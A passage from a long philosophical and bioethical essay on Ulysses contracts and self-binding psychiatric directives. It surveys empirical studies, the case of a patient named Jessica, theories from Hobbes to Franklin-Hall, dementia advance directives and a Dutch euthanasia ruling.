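The 77 per cent figure needs some caution. Only about 6 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, counting both patients and carers. Those who gave reasons were mostly white British women, many of them with degrees. The question began, "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", which may have encouraged agreement. It didn't mention compulsory treatment, only whether others should respect a care plan that the person no longer agreed with during an episode. At least one opponent seems to have imagined a plan that would keep a dangerously ill person at home. The survey is good evidence that many people want their earlier wishes to count, but weaker evidence that 77 per cent would sign a request for their own detention.

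Van Melle and colleagues interviewed people with experience of enforceable directives: seven patients who had one, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Several said that a directive gave patients more control and made early treatment possible. It could even prevent compulsion, because reminding a patient of her own plan might persuade her to accept help voluntarily. A psychologist recalled a patient who recovered much more slowly when medication started late. The patient's directive allowed it to start early.

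Participants in the same interviews also described failures. One patient's directive asked for medication immediately on admission, but the ward didn't learn of the directive for a week. Other participants worried that the preferred drug or hospital might be unavailable when needed. Participants said few people complete a directive because many professionals know little about directives, drafting takes time, and some patients lack motivation or insight into their illness. They also said slow court procedures made some professionals reluctant to help.

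Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, asked 22 patients, relatives, professionals and researchers in Germany about these directives, which German law does not offer. Patients and relatives generally saw early admission as help, even if involuntary, but were more critical of early forced medication. People may therefore want to bind themselves to one part of a treatment plan and not another.

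Scholten and colleagues then compared findings from Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Participants in all three countries hoped for early treatment, more control and better relationships with professionals. They worried about pressure from relatives or doctors during drafting, about how mental capacity would be judged and about whether staff would find the document in a crisis. German professionals worried more than the others about losing flexibility, perhaps because German law does not let them override an advance directive for the patient's own good.

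Few participants raised the deeper objections that philosophers and lawyers discuss, such as whether consent can expire. Van Melle and colleagues suggest that these objections therefore do not apply in practice, but the evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Their seven patients had all chosen to have a directive and came to the study through their own professionals. Someone who believed that her manic self deserved a say would probably not have signed one. The three-country comparison isn't independent confirmation either, because the research teams compared their own studies and agreed on what they had in common.

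### What happened to Jessica

Jessica finished her document in August 2021. It went into her health records with an alert for staff to read it if she had a crisis, and her GP and trusted relatives received copies. She told the researchers that professionals should follow the plan even if she later contradicted it, because writing it was "me being my best friend".

When she began to relapse the following year, she agreed with the plan at first. As the mania grew, she rejected it and told staff that she had written it while depressed. This was partly true, but the record showed that the drafting had stopped while she was low and resumed after she recovered. It also contained a psychiatrist's capacity assessment and her own account of how she behaved when manic. The clinicians detained her and did not find the decision especially difficult.

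Almost a year after the detention, when she was well again, Jessica said they had been right to follow her earlier wishes. She wanted to keep the self-binding clause, but she had found the assessment frightening, with so many people in her home. She added a request that the police come only if necessary, partly for the sake of her children.

Schelling questioned how much Ahab's thanks could prove, since Ahab was no longer in pain when he gave them. Jessica's approval is stronger evidence because she had asked for the treatment beforehand and still stood by that request afterwards. Stephenson and colleagues see the prior request as filling a gap in the "thank-you theory" of involuntary treatment, which relied on approval after treatment.

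The system worked poorly. At least thirteen health professionals dealt with Jessica on her way into hospital, but only two used her document when planning treatment. Both had worked in a team that included members of the research project. Staff in an ordinary service might not have read such a document, however carefully the patient had written it.

One case also can't show how often this goes well. The researchers chose Jessica partly because her experience captured self-binding clearly and she was keen to publish it. Her story doesn't show that the document got her into hospital sooner, either. One psychiatrist said it helped the team decide whether admission was necessary, but they still had to detain her under the ordinary law.

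### What nobody has measured

Stephenson and colleagues knew of no earlier research on what it is like to use a directive in a crisis, or on what people think of it afterwards. None of the surveys and interviews measured whether enforcing directives protects people's jobs, savings and relationships, or whether it shortens hospital stays. These studies also couldn't show how often clinicians act too early and detain someone who would have been fine.

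Evidence from related practices helps only a little. Scholten and colleagues cite studies in which ordinary psychiatric advance directives significantly reduced involuntary admissions. But a self-binding directive is meant to make some compulsory admissions happen earlier, so it could increase their number even while shortening each one. Research on involuntary treatment in general has found that many patients, and in some studies most, later approve of it, though the proportion varies between countries and these patients had not necessarily asked for it beforehand.

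A useful study would follow everyone who signed a directive, including those whose doctors never used it and those who came to regret it. Researchers would record what happened during each episode and ask for the person's view after recovery, preferably more than once. The Netherlands is an obvious place for such a study, but at about three authorisations a month, collecting a hundred cases would take almost three years, even if everyone agreed to take part.

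## Why should an earlier decision outweigh a later refusal?

The staff who detained Jessica had to act before they could know that she would approve, so they needed a reason to follow her document rather than her refusal. Philosophers and doctors have proposed several reasons, all of which face the old objection that nobody can really bind herself.

### Whoever can bind can release

Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that a sovereign's own laws never really constrain him, because he can repeal any that trouble him. Hobbes concluded that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*.

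In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer used this to argue against duties to oneself. Ben could release Ann from her obligation to sell him her house. In the same way, Ann could release herself from a duty to herself whenever she liked, so it hardly seems like a duty. Singer thought that people who talk about promising themselves something are only expressing resolve.

The philosopher Paul Schofield compares a person with a duty to herself to a detainee who holds the keys to her own handcuffs. Schaab replies that releasing herself may be harder than this suggests. In Kanygina's *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence* (2021), a release counts only if it is autonomous. Schaab retells Kanygina's example of two people who inject themselves with an experimental drug. A medical student does it out of bravado, while a leading scientist does it after weighing the risk to her health against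 a possible breakthrough. Only the scientist has released herself from a duty not to harm herself. On Schaab's own account, a man who owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper can't release himself from that duty merely because he would like to play video games.

If this is right, saying "I cancel it" may not be enough to cancel a commitment, but someone still has to decide which cancellations count.

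A Ulysses contract solves the practical problem by giving other people control of the restraints. But the crew are entitled to hold Odysseus only because he gave them permission, and people can normally withdraw permission. A patient who agrees to an operation on Monday can refuse it on Tuesday. The crew may also have promised to keep him tied, but they made that promise to Odysseus, and the person who receives a promise can usually waive it. So Hobbes's difficulty remains: Odysseus can still release himself, and the crew need a reason to ignore the release.

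### When she can no longer decide

The simplest reason is that the person lacks decision-making capacity when she refuses. This reason applies at the height of a manic episode. Doctors already override some refusals on this ground, so enforcing a contract then requires no new principle.

Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, use a distinction from the philosopher John Davis. In *disparity precommitment*, a competent person prepares for a time when she expects to be incompetent. In *parity precommitment*, she expects to still be competent at the later time. Parity precommitment is much more controversial, though early treatment may depend on it.

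Standing and Lawlor argue that even Odysseus might pass a capacity test while the Sirens sing. He could explain that everyone who has tried to reach them has died on the rocks, correctly add that this proves only that the attempt is very risky, and say that he can't think of a better way to die.

Doctors in Stockholm have faced this problem. People with borderline personality disorder, which involves rapid changes of emotion and self-destructive impulses, sometimes come to an emergency unit and ask for compulsory detention, saying that they won't be able to resist the urge to kill themselves if they are free to leave. In *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) argue that doctors should not agree to these requests.

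One of their reasons is that these patients can generally make treatment decisions, even in a crisis. Strong emotions and suicidal impulses don't show that a patient lacks capacity, and doctors should still treat her as competent if her capacity is only slightly reduced. If doctors keep her in treatment when she asks to leave, they are therefore probably overriding a competent refusal.

Lundahl and colleagues also doubt that detention helps. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against it for this disorder because it may weaken a patient's ability to look after herself. There is no good evidence that hospital admission protects these patients from suicide, and some studies link the use of crisis services to a higher risk later. Those studies did not examine compulsory care separately, and nobody knows whether a single night's detention does the same harm. Still,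 a patient who asks for help presumably wants help that works, so this objection would matter even if doctors could show that she lacked capacity.

Lundahl and colleagues would allow compulsory care only where there is sufficient reason to believe both that the patient lacks capacity and that the care will benefit her. Both conditions still apply if she requested the care in advance. They take no position on contracts for other diagnoses, though they say the case for them may be stronger in mania.

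### Which wish is really hers?

Another reason for enforcement, which Theo van Willigenburg and Patrick Delaere defended in 2005, is that the later refusal isn't authentic. On their view, a person's authentic desires are the long-held ones that fit her deeper values, and a Ulysses contract protects them from short-lived desires that don't fit those values. The view fits someone who for decades has wanted to live but who wants to die for one week of every episode. It could apply even if she keeps her decision-making capacity throughout.

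Lundahl and colleagues object that nobody can reliably tell which of two conflicting desires is authentic. Assuming it must be the one in the contract takes for granted what needs to be shown. People change their minds, and a patient whose new wishes never counted would become "a prisoner of her previous self". A desire isn't inauthentic just because it is impulsive or destructive. They suspect that observers decide which outcome would be better for the patient and then call it what she really wants.

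That suspicion is reasonable, because the survey respondent who enjoyed mania and felt productive during it might have given a different answer about which self was real. To avoid the problem, an assessor would need a way to judge a refusal without first asking whether it is wise.

### A plan made for this moment

Spellecy's *Reviving Ulysses Contracts* (2003) describes Lucy, a professor of microbiology with schizophrenia. Medication controls her illness with few side effects, but after a long healthy period she decides she no longer needs it. She becomes distrustful and then paranoid, disappears, and lives on the streets until the police arrest her. A hospital treats her and she goes back to work, but eventually the same thing happens again.

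Spellecy relies on the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 theory of intention. As on Verbeek's account, a plan resists reconsideration in a way that a passing desire does not. If Lucy has a contract, her doctors should ask whether she has rationally reconsidered the plan in it. If she has, she has changed her mind, and they should let her go. If she has merely stopped wanting the medication, the plan stands. The doctors assess how she reached her refusal, not whether they would have chosen the same.

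Ulysses contracts face the charge of strong paternalism, which means overriding someone's competent choice for her own good. Spellecy argues that enforcing some of them would be only weak paternalism, because the later refusal isn't fully the person's own choice.

Lucy's case also shows how hard the test could be to apply. Her reason for stopping her medication is that she hasn't relapsed for a long time. This is a bad reason, because the medication has kept her well, but many competent people reason this badly about their health. It is unclear how good her reconsideration has to be. People also abandon diets and degrees on a whim, and nobody may force them to continue. A plan can give Lucy a reason to keep taking her medication without giving her doctors a right to make her take it.

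### Overriding a competent refusal

Standing and Lawlor accept that Lucy may still be competent when she refuses, but argue that doctors may sometimes enforce her contract anyway. They focus on *spiralling*, their term for the period between health and relapse when early symptoms have appeared and prompt treatment might still prevent the worst. They base their argument on four considerations, to be weighed together.

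First, competence comes in degrees. Lucy may pass the usual test of competence as her condition worsens and still be less competent than when she signed the contract. Doctors could compare her competence at the two times, or set a higher pass mark for somebody with a contract and a history of relapse. Second, the contract protects what matters most to her, such as her relationships and principles.

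Third, the interference is temporary. If a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge and nobody can shout a warning, a passer-by may grab him. Once it is clear that he knows about the damage and still wants to cross, the passer-by should let go. Standing and Lawlor think doctors may likewise treat Lucy until she is stable and then let her keep, change or cancel the contract.

In their fourth point, Standing and Lawlor respond to doctors who think that treating Lucy by force would do harm, whereas leaving her alone would only allow it. They agree that doing harm is generally worse than allowing it. But a father who lets his baby starve is no better than one who smothers her, because the baby depends on him and he has a duty to care for her. They argue that a doctor who ignores Lucy's contract could be guilty of similar neglect.

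They also suggest a practical way to recognise a real change of mind. In one version of Jack's story, he makes an appointment with his doctor and cancels his contract. In the other, the police have arrested him, a friend says he has stopped taking his medication, and he first objects to the contract when a psychiatrist arrives to treat him. Spiralling tends to make people impulsive, so a spiralling patient is unlikely to make the appointment.

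This clue is sensible but could mislead, because some people discover that they object to forced treatment only when they are about to receive it. The bridge comparison is also imperfect, since questioning the man takes a minute and leaves his state of mind unchanged, whereas treatment takes much longer and is meant to change Lucy's state of mind before anyone asks her again. Everybody is also less competent on some days than on others, and Lundahl and colleagues say that a slightly less competent patient should still have the final word. Standing and Lawlor's case therefore depends heavily on Lucy's contract and her record of relapses, which most people with a temporary dip in competence don't have. They admit that doctors will occasionally treat somebody who has genuinely changed her mind, but they consider the risk small enough to accept.

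### Thanks afterwards

A person's later gratitude might also justify enforcement. This justification fits cases like Jessica's, in which she recovers and returns to something close to the outlook she had when she signed.

Hallich (2024) argues in *Ulysses revisited* that a Ulysses contract justifies doctors in treating the patient and protects them from blame and sanctions, but that her consent in retrospect determines whether the treatment was right. If she doesn't consent, the doctors were justified in treating her but still acted wrongly. If they ignore the contract and she later approves, they did the right thing. Hallich concludes that these contracts should not be morally or legally binding.

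This explains how a doctor could follow a patient's instructions in good faith and still owe her an apology. But it gives the doctor little help at the time, because he can only guess what she will think later. Some patients might also come to accept whichever choice the doctor made, in which case enforcing the contract and ignoring it would both turn out to be right. And gratitude would prove little if the treatment itself caused it, for example by making patients content with anything done to them.

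### What she values when she refuses

Franklin-Hall proposes a more precise test in *Binding the Self*. Under this test, a person has authority to enter a Ulysses contract only insofar as her will when she signs expresses her values better than her will when she later refuses. The values that count are those that are still hers at the time of the refusal.

This condition uses Jessica's values at the time of the refusal. The earlier decision gets no extra weight for having come first or for having been made calmly. If her job and children still mattered to her while she was manic, the plan she had written expressed her values better than her refusal did, and the staff who followed it were respecting her values at the time, even as they detained her. If the two had expressed her values equally well, her refusal would have prevailed, because the condition requires the earlier decision to express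 them better.

The account of values in *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) helps explain how Jessica could still have values she was ignoring. On this account, a person values roughly what she considers worthwhile when she reflects calmly and can compare her concerns. She keeps her values when she is asleep or preoccupied. The strength of an urge doesn't determine whether she values acting on it, since people disown some of their strongest urges.

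A value can also remain a person's own after she loses the ability to understand and appreciate it. If she still has that ability, it makes sense to ask her why she gave the value up, so she is *answerable* for the change and the value is no longer hers. Franklin-Hall's example is Don, who once meant to stay a bachelor all his life and is now very happy with his wife and child. He finds his old outlook alien, but he can see what appealed to him about having no family responsibilities, so he is answerable for the change and the old value is no longer his. If young Don had asked his friends to stop him from ever marrying, they would have no authority to do so under Franklin-Hall's condition.

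Illness can take away a person's ability to appreciate something she used to value without her changing her mind about it. Asking her why she changed her mind would then make no sense, so Franklin-Hall still treats the value as hers. The 2024 article develops this idea for people with dementia, and concerns what is good for them rather than who has the right to decide. But Franklin-Hall notes in it that the same idea appears in *Binding the Self* as the "Answerability Approach".

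Franklin-Hall's condition helps explain why capacity matters without making it decisive. When a person loses capacity, her refusals often express her values poorly, but not always. Suppose a manic patient refuses olanzapine because it makes her gain weight, which she also hated when she was well. Her refusal may express her values even if she fails a capacity test. Somebody with full capacity can also act against her values through weakness of will, as Nora might when she takes the 10. The condition could therefore support some contracts that have nothing to do with illness.

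It also gives a reply to Hobbes. The person who signed can still release herself, but only if the release expresses her values at least as well as the contract does.

This seems the most promising reason for enforcement, because it explains when several of the other reasons should count. A long-standing desire or a plan deserves weight if it reflects something the person still values. Later gratitude can be evidence that those enforcing the contract judged the person's values correctly.

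Somebody still has to make a difficult judgment. Lundahl and colleagues' objection to authenticity applies here too, because clinicians could mistake their own preferences for the patient's values. Jessica's staff had her written reasons and a record of earlier episodes from which she had recovered. Without that kind of evidence, they might have had little idea which of her two instructions better expressed her values.

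If the staff may detain Jessica because detention fits her values, why did she need to sign anything? A sister who knew her well might have reached the same conclusion. The words "only insofar as" may explain why. They make the requirement that detention fit her values a limit on a person's power to bind herself, so Jessica's signature can count against her later refusal only when that requirement is met. The requirement doesn't allow a sister to enforce Jessica's values without a contract.

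### Conditions for enforcement

Most of these writers could accept the first six conditions below, though few of them state all six. They disagree about the last three.

1. The person signs with decision-making capacity, on her own initiative and without pressure. (Largely agreed.)
2. She knows from experience what she is preparing for. Standing and Lawlor would require a set number of previous relapses. (Largely agreed for psychiatric contracts.)
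3. There is good reason to expect enforcement to help her. Standing and Lawlor would limit contracts to treatments that have already worked for her, and Lundahl and colleagues reject contracts whose benefit is uncertain. (Largely agreed.)
4. The contract states what triggers it, who may act, what they may do and when they must stop. She can also name a degree of force beyond which they must abandon it. (Largely agreed.)
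5. She can change or cancel the contract when she is well, and she reviews it regularly. (Largely agreed.)
6. Somebody other than the person treating her helps to check the contract and its use. (Largely agreed.)
7. She lacks capacity when she refuses. Lundahl and colleagues require this before doctors may use compulsion, while Standing and Lawlor do not. (Disputed.)
8. If she still has capacity, something else shows that her refusal should not prevail. It might conflict with her long-held desires, come without rational reconsideration, or express her values less well than the contract does. (Disputed, both on whether any such defect is enough and on which one matters.)
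9. She approves afterwards. Hallich makes the rightness of enforcement depend on this, but on the other accounts her approval is at most evidence that the decision was right. (Disputed.)

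## Does an earlier self keep any say once its values have changed?

Jessica's mania ended, so the people who had detained her could later ask what she thought. Other changes of value can last for the rest of a person's life, whether because she has reconsidered or because a disease has destroyed her old outlook. Nobody can then settle the matter by waiting for the earlier self to return.

### The Russian and his wife

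In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. By middle age he has become cynical, and he asks her to revoke the document.

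Parfit thinks she might well refuse. To her, doing what her husband now wants could feel like betraying the young man she married.

This case is harder than Odysseus's because nothing clouds the older man's judgment. Parfit reports the common belief that people of sound mind can always release others from promises made to them, and that Odysseus is an exception only because he faces extraordinary temptation. If the wife shares that belief, she can consistently refuse her husband only if she thinks that, in some sense, she made her promise to someone else.

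Parfit's theory of personal identity gives the wife a way to think so. On this theory, a person's survival consists largely in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits, which can be stronger or weaker. Parfit compares it to a nation's survival. Once historians know what the Norman Conquest changed in England, they have no further fact to discover about whether the old nation survived. If the connections within a life become weak enough, it may likewise be more accurate to speak of an earlier self and a later one. The wife's promise would then resemble a promise to a dead man to look after his children, which nobody can now release her from.

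Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses Parfit's theory against Parfit's example. Parfit also holds that a promise binds only the self who makes it. If the middle-aged husband is a different self, then the young man has signed away land that will belong to somebody else. The wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so she may no longer have to keep her earlier self's promise. Beck argues that the theory even makes her the husband's widow rather than his wife, since the self she married is gone. Beck adds that the husband keeps many of his youthful memories and traits, and that his wife made her promise to the whole young man, "not only to the socialist aspect of him". He may therefore keep some power to release her.

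These objections seriously weaken the claim that the wife must refuse because her husband is now someone else. They don't remove the feeling that she owes the young man some loyalty, but part of that feeling may come from sympathy with his politics. In the version Parfit published in 1984, which Beck quotes, the young man asks his wife to regard the older one as his "corrupted later self". Suppose instead that a young landowner fears he will become a socialist, and makes his wife promise never to let him give the estate away. Someone who thinks this wife may release her husband, but the first wife may not, is judging the two sets of ideals rather than the authority of earlier selves.

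### Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska on dementia

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of the earlier self in cases of dementia. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he argued that others should respect even decisions that look bad for the person making them, because autonomy allows people to shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. He preferred this explanation to the claim that people usually know their own interests best, which doesn't explain why others let people smoke when the smokers themselves think they shouldn't. Someone who writes down how others should treat her if she develops dementia is making a decision of this kind about her life as a whole. Dworkin concluded that autonomy requires others to follow it even if she later pleads for the opposite.

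That doesn't make every Ulysses contract binding. Dworkin imagined a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, which his religion forbids, even if he later asks for one. He wants, "like Ulysses, to be tied to the mast". If he later begs for a transfusion he needs while he is competent, Dworkin thinks doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if an accident has left him deranged, Dworkin thinks they should follow the document, because he no longer has the capacity to change his mind in a way that counts. By this test the older Russian may keep his land, since he is as competent as the young man was.

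Dworkin admitted that the view has "austere consequences", which his later example of Margo illustrates. Byers (2020), in *Eudaimonia and well-being*, describes her as a sociable middle-aged woman with advancing dementia who clearly enjoyed her life and expressed no wish to die. Dworkin held that if someone like Margo had earlier written a directive refusing treatment in that condition, others should follow it, for instance by leaving an infection untreated.

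Dworkin thought that following Margo's earlier wishes would be in her best interests and would also respect her autonomy. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he distinguished *experiential interests*, interests in having enjoyable experiences, from *critical interests*, interests in having what one values come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* illustrates critical interests with a sailor who wants his wooden boat preserved, which other people can do for his sake after he is dead. On Dworkin's view, other people can also protect Margo from a life she once thought undignified, although she no longer minds it.

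The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argued that decisions about Margo should serve her present interests, since they can affect only her present and future and come too late to help the woman she used to be. When she signed her directive, Margo also couldn't know how dementia would change her appreciation of life. Dresser raised the possibility, suggested by Parfit's theory, that a drastic enough change leaves a different person, whose treatment the signer has no right to dictate.

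Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, took a position between them in 1999. A woman with moderate Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to plan her day but still believe that her family matters. Dworkin would set her present values aside because she can't run her life by them. Jaworska thinks being able to value things is enough for her present values to count, because carers can do the planning. Jaworska later required only *caring*, a lasting emotional attachment that needs no judgment about whether its object is good. On this view, others should go back to what a patient used to value only when she can no longer care about anything.

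### Values lost and values revised

Franklin-Hall agrees with Dworkin and Jaworska that former values can matter, but objects to making everything depend on one threshold. *Remaining True to Ourselves* describes an invented case, Ms. Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and lives at home with the help of carers. Her daughter Claire notices that family heirlooms are disappearing and suspects the carers, but Ms. Bell has been giving the heirlooms to neighbours and friends, with real joy. She used to think it very important to keep them in the family. When Claire reminds her of this, she makes a joke and changes the subject.

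Ms. Bell still cares about making people happy, so on Jaworska's later view her old wish about the heirlooms has no weight. If she stopped caring about the heirlooms at 85 and became unable to care about anything at 88, the old wish would lose its importance for three years and then regain it. Claire could foresee this when her mother was 85, and might wonder whether to start rescuing the heirlooms for the sake of the woman her mother would be at 88. Franklin-Hall thinks this is too strange to be right. Whether an old value still matters should depend on what has happened to that value, not on whether the person cares about other things.

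Franklin-Hall's alternative, the *Revision Model*, takes each value separately. Franklin-Hall first explains why present values normally prevail, even though judgment can get worse with age and the young Russian could complain that he rejects his later outlook just as firmly as the older man rejects his. On this account, values are judgments about what is worthwhile, and people make up their minds about such things over time. To take someone seriously as doing this, others have to treat her latest conclusion as replacing the one before. If they gave weight to every opinion she has ever held, they would ignore the work she did in changing them.

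That reason doesn't apply if she never reconsidered her view. When dementia destroys a patient's ability to understand why something mattered to her, she hasn't revised her view of it. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie, whom Franklin-Hall quotes, wrote that such a patient "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind". Her old view is still the last judgment she made on the question herself, and Franklin-Hall calls her continuing stake in it an *enduring interest*.

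Everything then turns on whether she is *answerable* for the change, meaning that she can still understand and appreciate the value she gave up. Franklin-Hall's examples show how little and how much this requires:

- She need not have decided to change. Someone too busy to think about her old ideals may let them fade, but she is answerable if she could still have reflected on them.
- She need not remember. After the kind of amnesia that happens in films, an otherwise healthy person can learn what she used to care about and think through the reasons again.
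- Causing the change doesn't make her answerable for it. If a man's own recklessness leaves him with a brain injury that alters his values, he bears some blame for the injury, but he still can't explain why he changed his mind.
- Knowing what a word means may not be enough. Mr. Amato wanders half-dressed around his care home, although privacy once mattered a great deal to him. Perhaps he could still define privacy, but if dementia has removed any feeling for why it matters, he isn't answerable for losing the value.

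Franklin-Hall discusses Jaworska's case of Mr. O'Connor, a deeply religious man who thought it unacceptable to take his own life or refuse lifesaving treatment. As Alzheimer's disease weakened his capacity for complex reasoning, his religious beliefs gradually faded. Now he is grieving for his wife and says he is ready to die. If he can no longer understand his old convictions, they should still count when others consider what is good for him, but they wouldn't if he had lost his faith through grief while fully understanding what it had meant to him.

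Don, the contented husband who once planned to remain a bachelor, falls into the other category because he can still imagine someone caring as much about a bachelor's freedom as he once did. Franklin-Hall concedes that the difference between Don and Mr. Amato may be one of degree, so some cases may be hard to classify.

Ms. Bell may be one of them. Her joke could mean that she no longer understands why the heirlooms mattered, or that she understands and is tired of the subject. Franklin-Hall would have people talk to her about her past before drawing a conclusion, because except in the most severe cases, a diagnosis alone doesn't show which values a person has lost.

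Even a value that a person never revised may have little force now. If she loved city life for the way it made her feel, and it no longer makes her feel that way, her old love of it gives her no reason to live in a city. Views that rest on a false prediction, such as an exaggerated fear of dementia, also deserve less weight. The old values most likely to keep their force concern things like projects she has nearly finished, relationships, loyalty to a group, and how she wants others to treat her. Ms. Bell's heirlooms belonged to a family tradition that she wanted to continue after her, so her loss of interest doesn't obviously make that wish irrelevant.

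Her pleasure in giving things away counts too. To weigh the two, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining what Ms. Bell would want just before her impairment began, if she could watch her present self, sympathised with her, and knew that she was about to take her place. She might ask Claire to put one clock somewhere safe and let her present self enjoy giving away the rest. Franklin-Hall accepts that this method may seem to favour the earlier self, but only the unimpaired Ms. Bell could consider both points of view.

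The model concerns what is good for people, which is only part of what determines what others may do to them, but it still helps with the Russian's case. He can explain exactly why he once wanted to give the land away, so he is answerable for the change, and the old ideals are no longer among his values. Under Franklin-Hall's 2023 condition for Ulysses contracts, which counts only values that are still the person's own, his wife would then have no authority to hold him to his plan, even though his outlook has changed completely.

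### Does it matter how the values changed?

Emily Walsh suggested in 2020 that living with dementia may be a *transformative experience*, one that changes a person's values and that she couldn't have properly imagined beforehand. In that case observers can't assume that a patient's new preferences come from failing faculties, because she may have learned something. Franklin-Hall agrees that this possibility matters, which is why the imagined Ms. Bell gets to see her later life. But Franklin-Hall rejects Walsh's suggestion that nobody can ever reasonably infer what caused the change. When a devoted grandmother no longer recognises her grandchildren, few people would conclude that she has reconsidered how important they are.

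The reply works for the grandmother but less well for Margo. People without dementia also discover that they can be happy with a simpler life than they had planned. Margo may have discovered this too and lost the ability to explain it, so a test of whether she can give an account of her old values could miss what she has learned.

Jennifer Hawkins argues that nothing can directly benefit a person at a given time unless she responds positively to it then, or would if she knew about it. On this principle, Margo's present attitude would settle what is good for her. Franklin-Hall tests the principle with the case of Jay, who abandoned his family 25 years ago and longs for his daughter's forgiveness. She leaves him a message forgiving him, but he is so ill that it merely annoys him, and he dies without recovering. Hawkins's principle implies that her forgiveness did Jay no good. It seems more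 natural to ask how he would have felt if he had been himself. Franklin-Hall thinks that little more is needed to justify counting the values that a dementia patient never revised. It may take more than that, because Jay still has his longing beneath the illness, whereas Ms. Bell may have lost her concern for the heirlooms entirely.

*The problem of value change* (*Bioethics*, 2024) attacks the Revision Model more directly. It rejects Karin Jongsma's distinction between "losing and choosing", according to which others need not respect a dementia patient's new values because they result from the disease rather than her choice. The article argues that if a patient can still value things, others should respect her current values, however they came about and even if they conflict with her earlier directive.

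One reason to ignore how a person's values changed is that healthy people don't choose most of their values either. Don, for example, didn't set out to become a family man. Franklin-Hall, though, requires only that Don can understand what he left behind, not that he chose the change, so the objection to Jongsma doesn't automatically defeat answerability. But ignoring the process completely would mean that if somebody secretly gave Ms. Bell a drug that made her want to hand over her heirlooms, her new wish would deserve the same respect as one she had reached by herself.

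*Dementia, Advance Directives, and Second‐Order Volitions* (2026) favours the earlier self in most cases. It relies on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of a *second-order volition*, which is a wish about which of one's desires should lead to action, such as a smoker's wish not to act on her craving. It argues that a patient who can no longer form such wishes can't meaningfully reject her old commitments. Franklin-Hall also asks whether the patient can still repudiate what she used to value, but would weigh her old preferences against her new ones rather than generally letting the old ones prevail.

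### A Dutch woman's directive

Dutch courts had to judge a doctor who ended a patient's life on the basis of her earlier written request. According to Courthouse News, the woman, who had Alzheimer's disease, signed a directive after her diagnosis in 2012, asking for euthanasia if she was ever admitted to a nursing home with dementia. Aleteia's *Dementia patients can still be killed even with a change of mind* (2020), which relies partly on CNN's reporting, adds that she had asked to choose the moment herself, "while still in my senses". Prosecutors said she gave "mixed signals" after she entered a home. The doctor, a geriatrician, ended her life there when she was 74, and members of her family had to hold her down.

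Prosecutors charged the doctor with murder, arguing that she should have done more to establish what the patient wanted. Buijsen, in *Mutatis Mutandis on Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, counts five bodies that ruled on the case over four years. The last was the Supreme Court, in April 2020. It upheld the doctor's acquittal and annulled a reprimand from the medical disciplinary board, as DutchNews.nl reported in *Supreme Court clears euthanasia doctor of murdering severe dementia patient* (2020).

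The Dutch Supreme Court held that a doctor may act on a written euthanasia request from a patient who now has advanced dementia, but only if the case meets all the legal requirements, including hopeless and unbearable suffering. BMJ's *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* (2020) explains that the document can replace a spoken request once the patient is no longer competent to make one. That November, the committees that review euthanasia cases relaxed their guidance for doctors, according to DutchNews.nl's *More room for doctors to grant euthanasia to deeply demented patients* (2020).

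The ruling doesn't fully fit either Dworkin's position or Dresser's. The earlier self can make the request, but the patient must be suffering now. Margo was enjoying herself, so she presumably wouldn't have qualified, whatever she had signed. The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) also described in its summary when a doctor *may* comply. That permission is much weaker than the enforcement a Ulysses contract is meant to secure.

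The woman's wishes were unclear, and nobody could clarify them afterwards. One set the time as her admission to a nursing home, while the other left the timing to her own judgment, which dementia would eventually take from her. Readers who stress the first wish will think the doctor did what she had asked, while others will think she never made the decision she had reserved for herself.

### A patient with a switch

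Ms. Bell can't return to her unimpaired state to say what she thinks of her later self. A Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease could do something close to this. Doctors had treated him with deep brain stimulation, which sends electrical pulses to part of the brain through implanted electrodes. With the stimulator on, he could move but was manic. With it off, he was mentally clear but severely disabled, and his doctors considered him competent to decide about his treatment. In that state he chose to have the stimulator on and, as he wished, was legally committed to a long-stay ward in a psychiatric hospital.

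Unlike Jessica, who used her clear periods to ask others to end her mania, this man asked during his for a life with mania in it. His doctors could follow his competent decision whether he was manic or clear, much as Dworkin would have wanted. They would have had more difficulty if he had demanded, while manic, that they turn the stimulator off. They could have checked whether he meant it only by turning it off and asking him, which would already have met his demand.

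Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, distinguish two effects of such treatment. It can determine whether a patient has decision-making capacity, and it can influence which option she chooses. The second effect is closer to a lasting change of values, because a patient might be competent whether the stimulator is on or off, but want different things in each state. Meier and D'Sa propose using the reversibility of stimulation to obtain more authentic preferences. This would be useful if a patient gave the same answer in both states. If her answers differed, someone would still have to decide which state reflected the real patient, and Lundahl and colleagues' doubts about authenticity would apply again.

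### Contracts and changed minds

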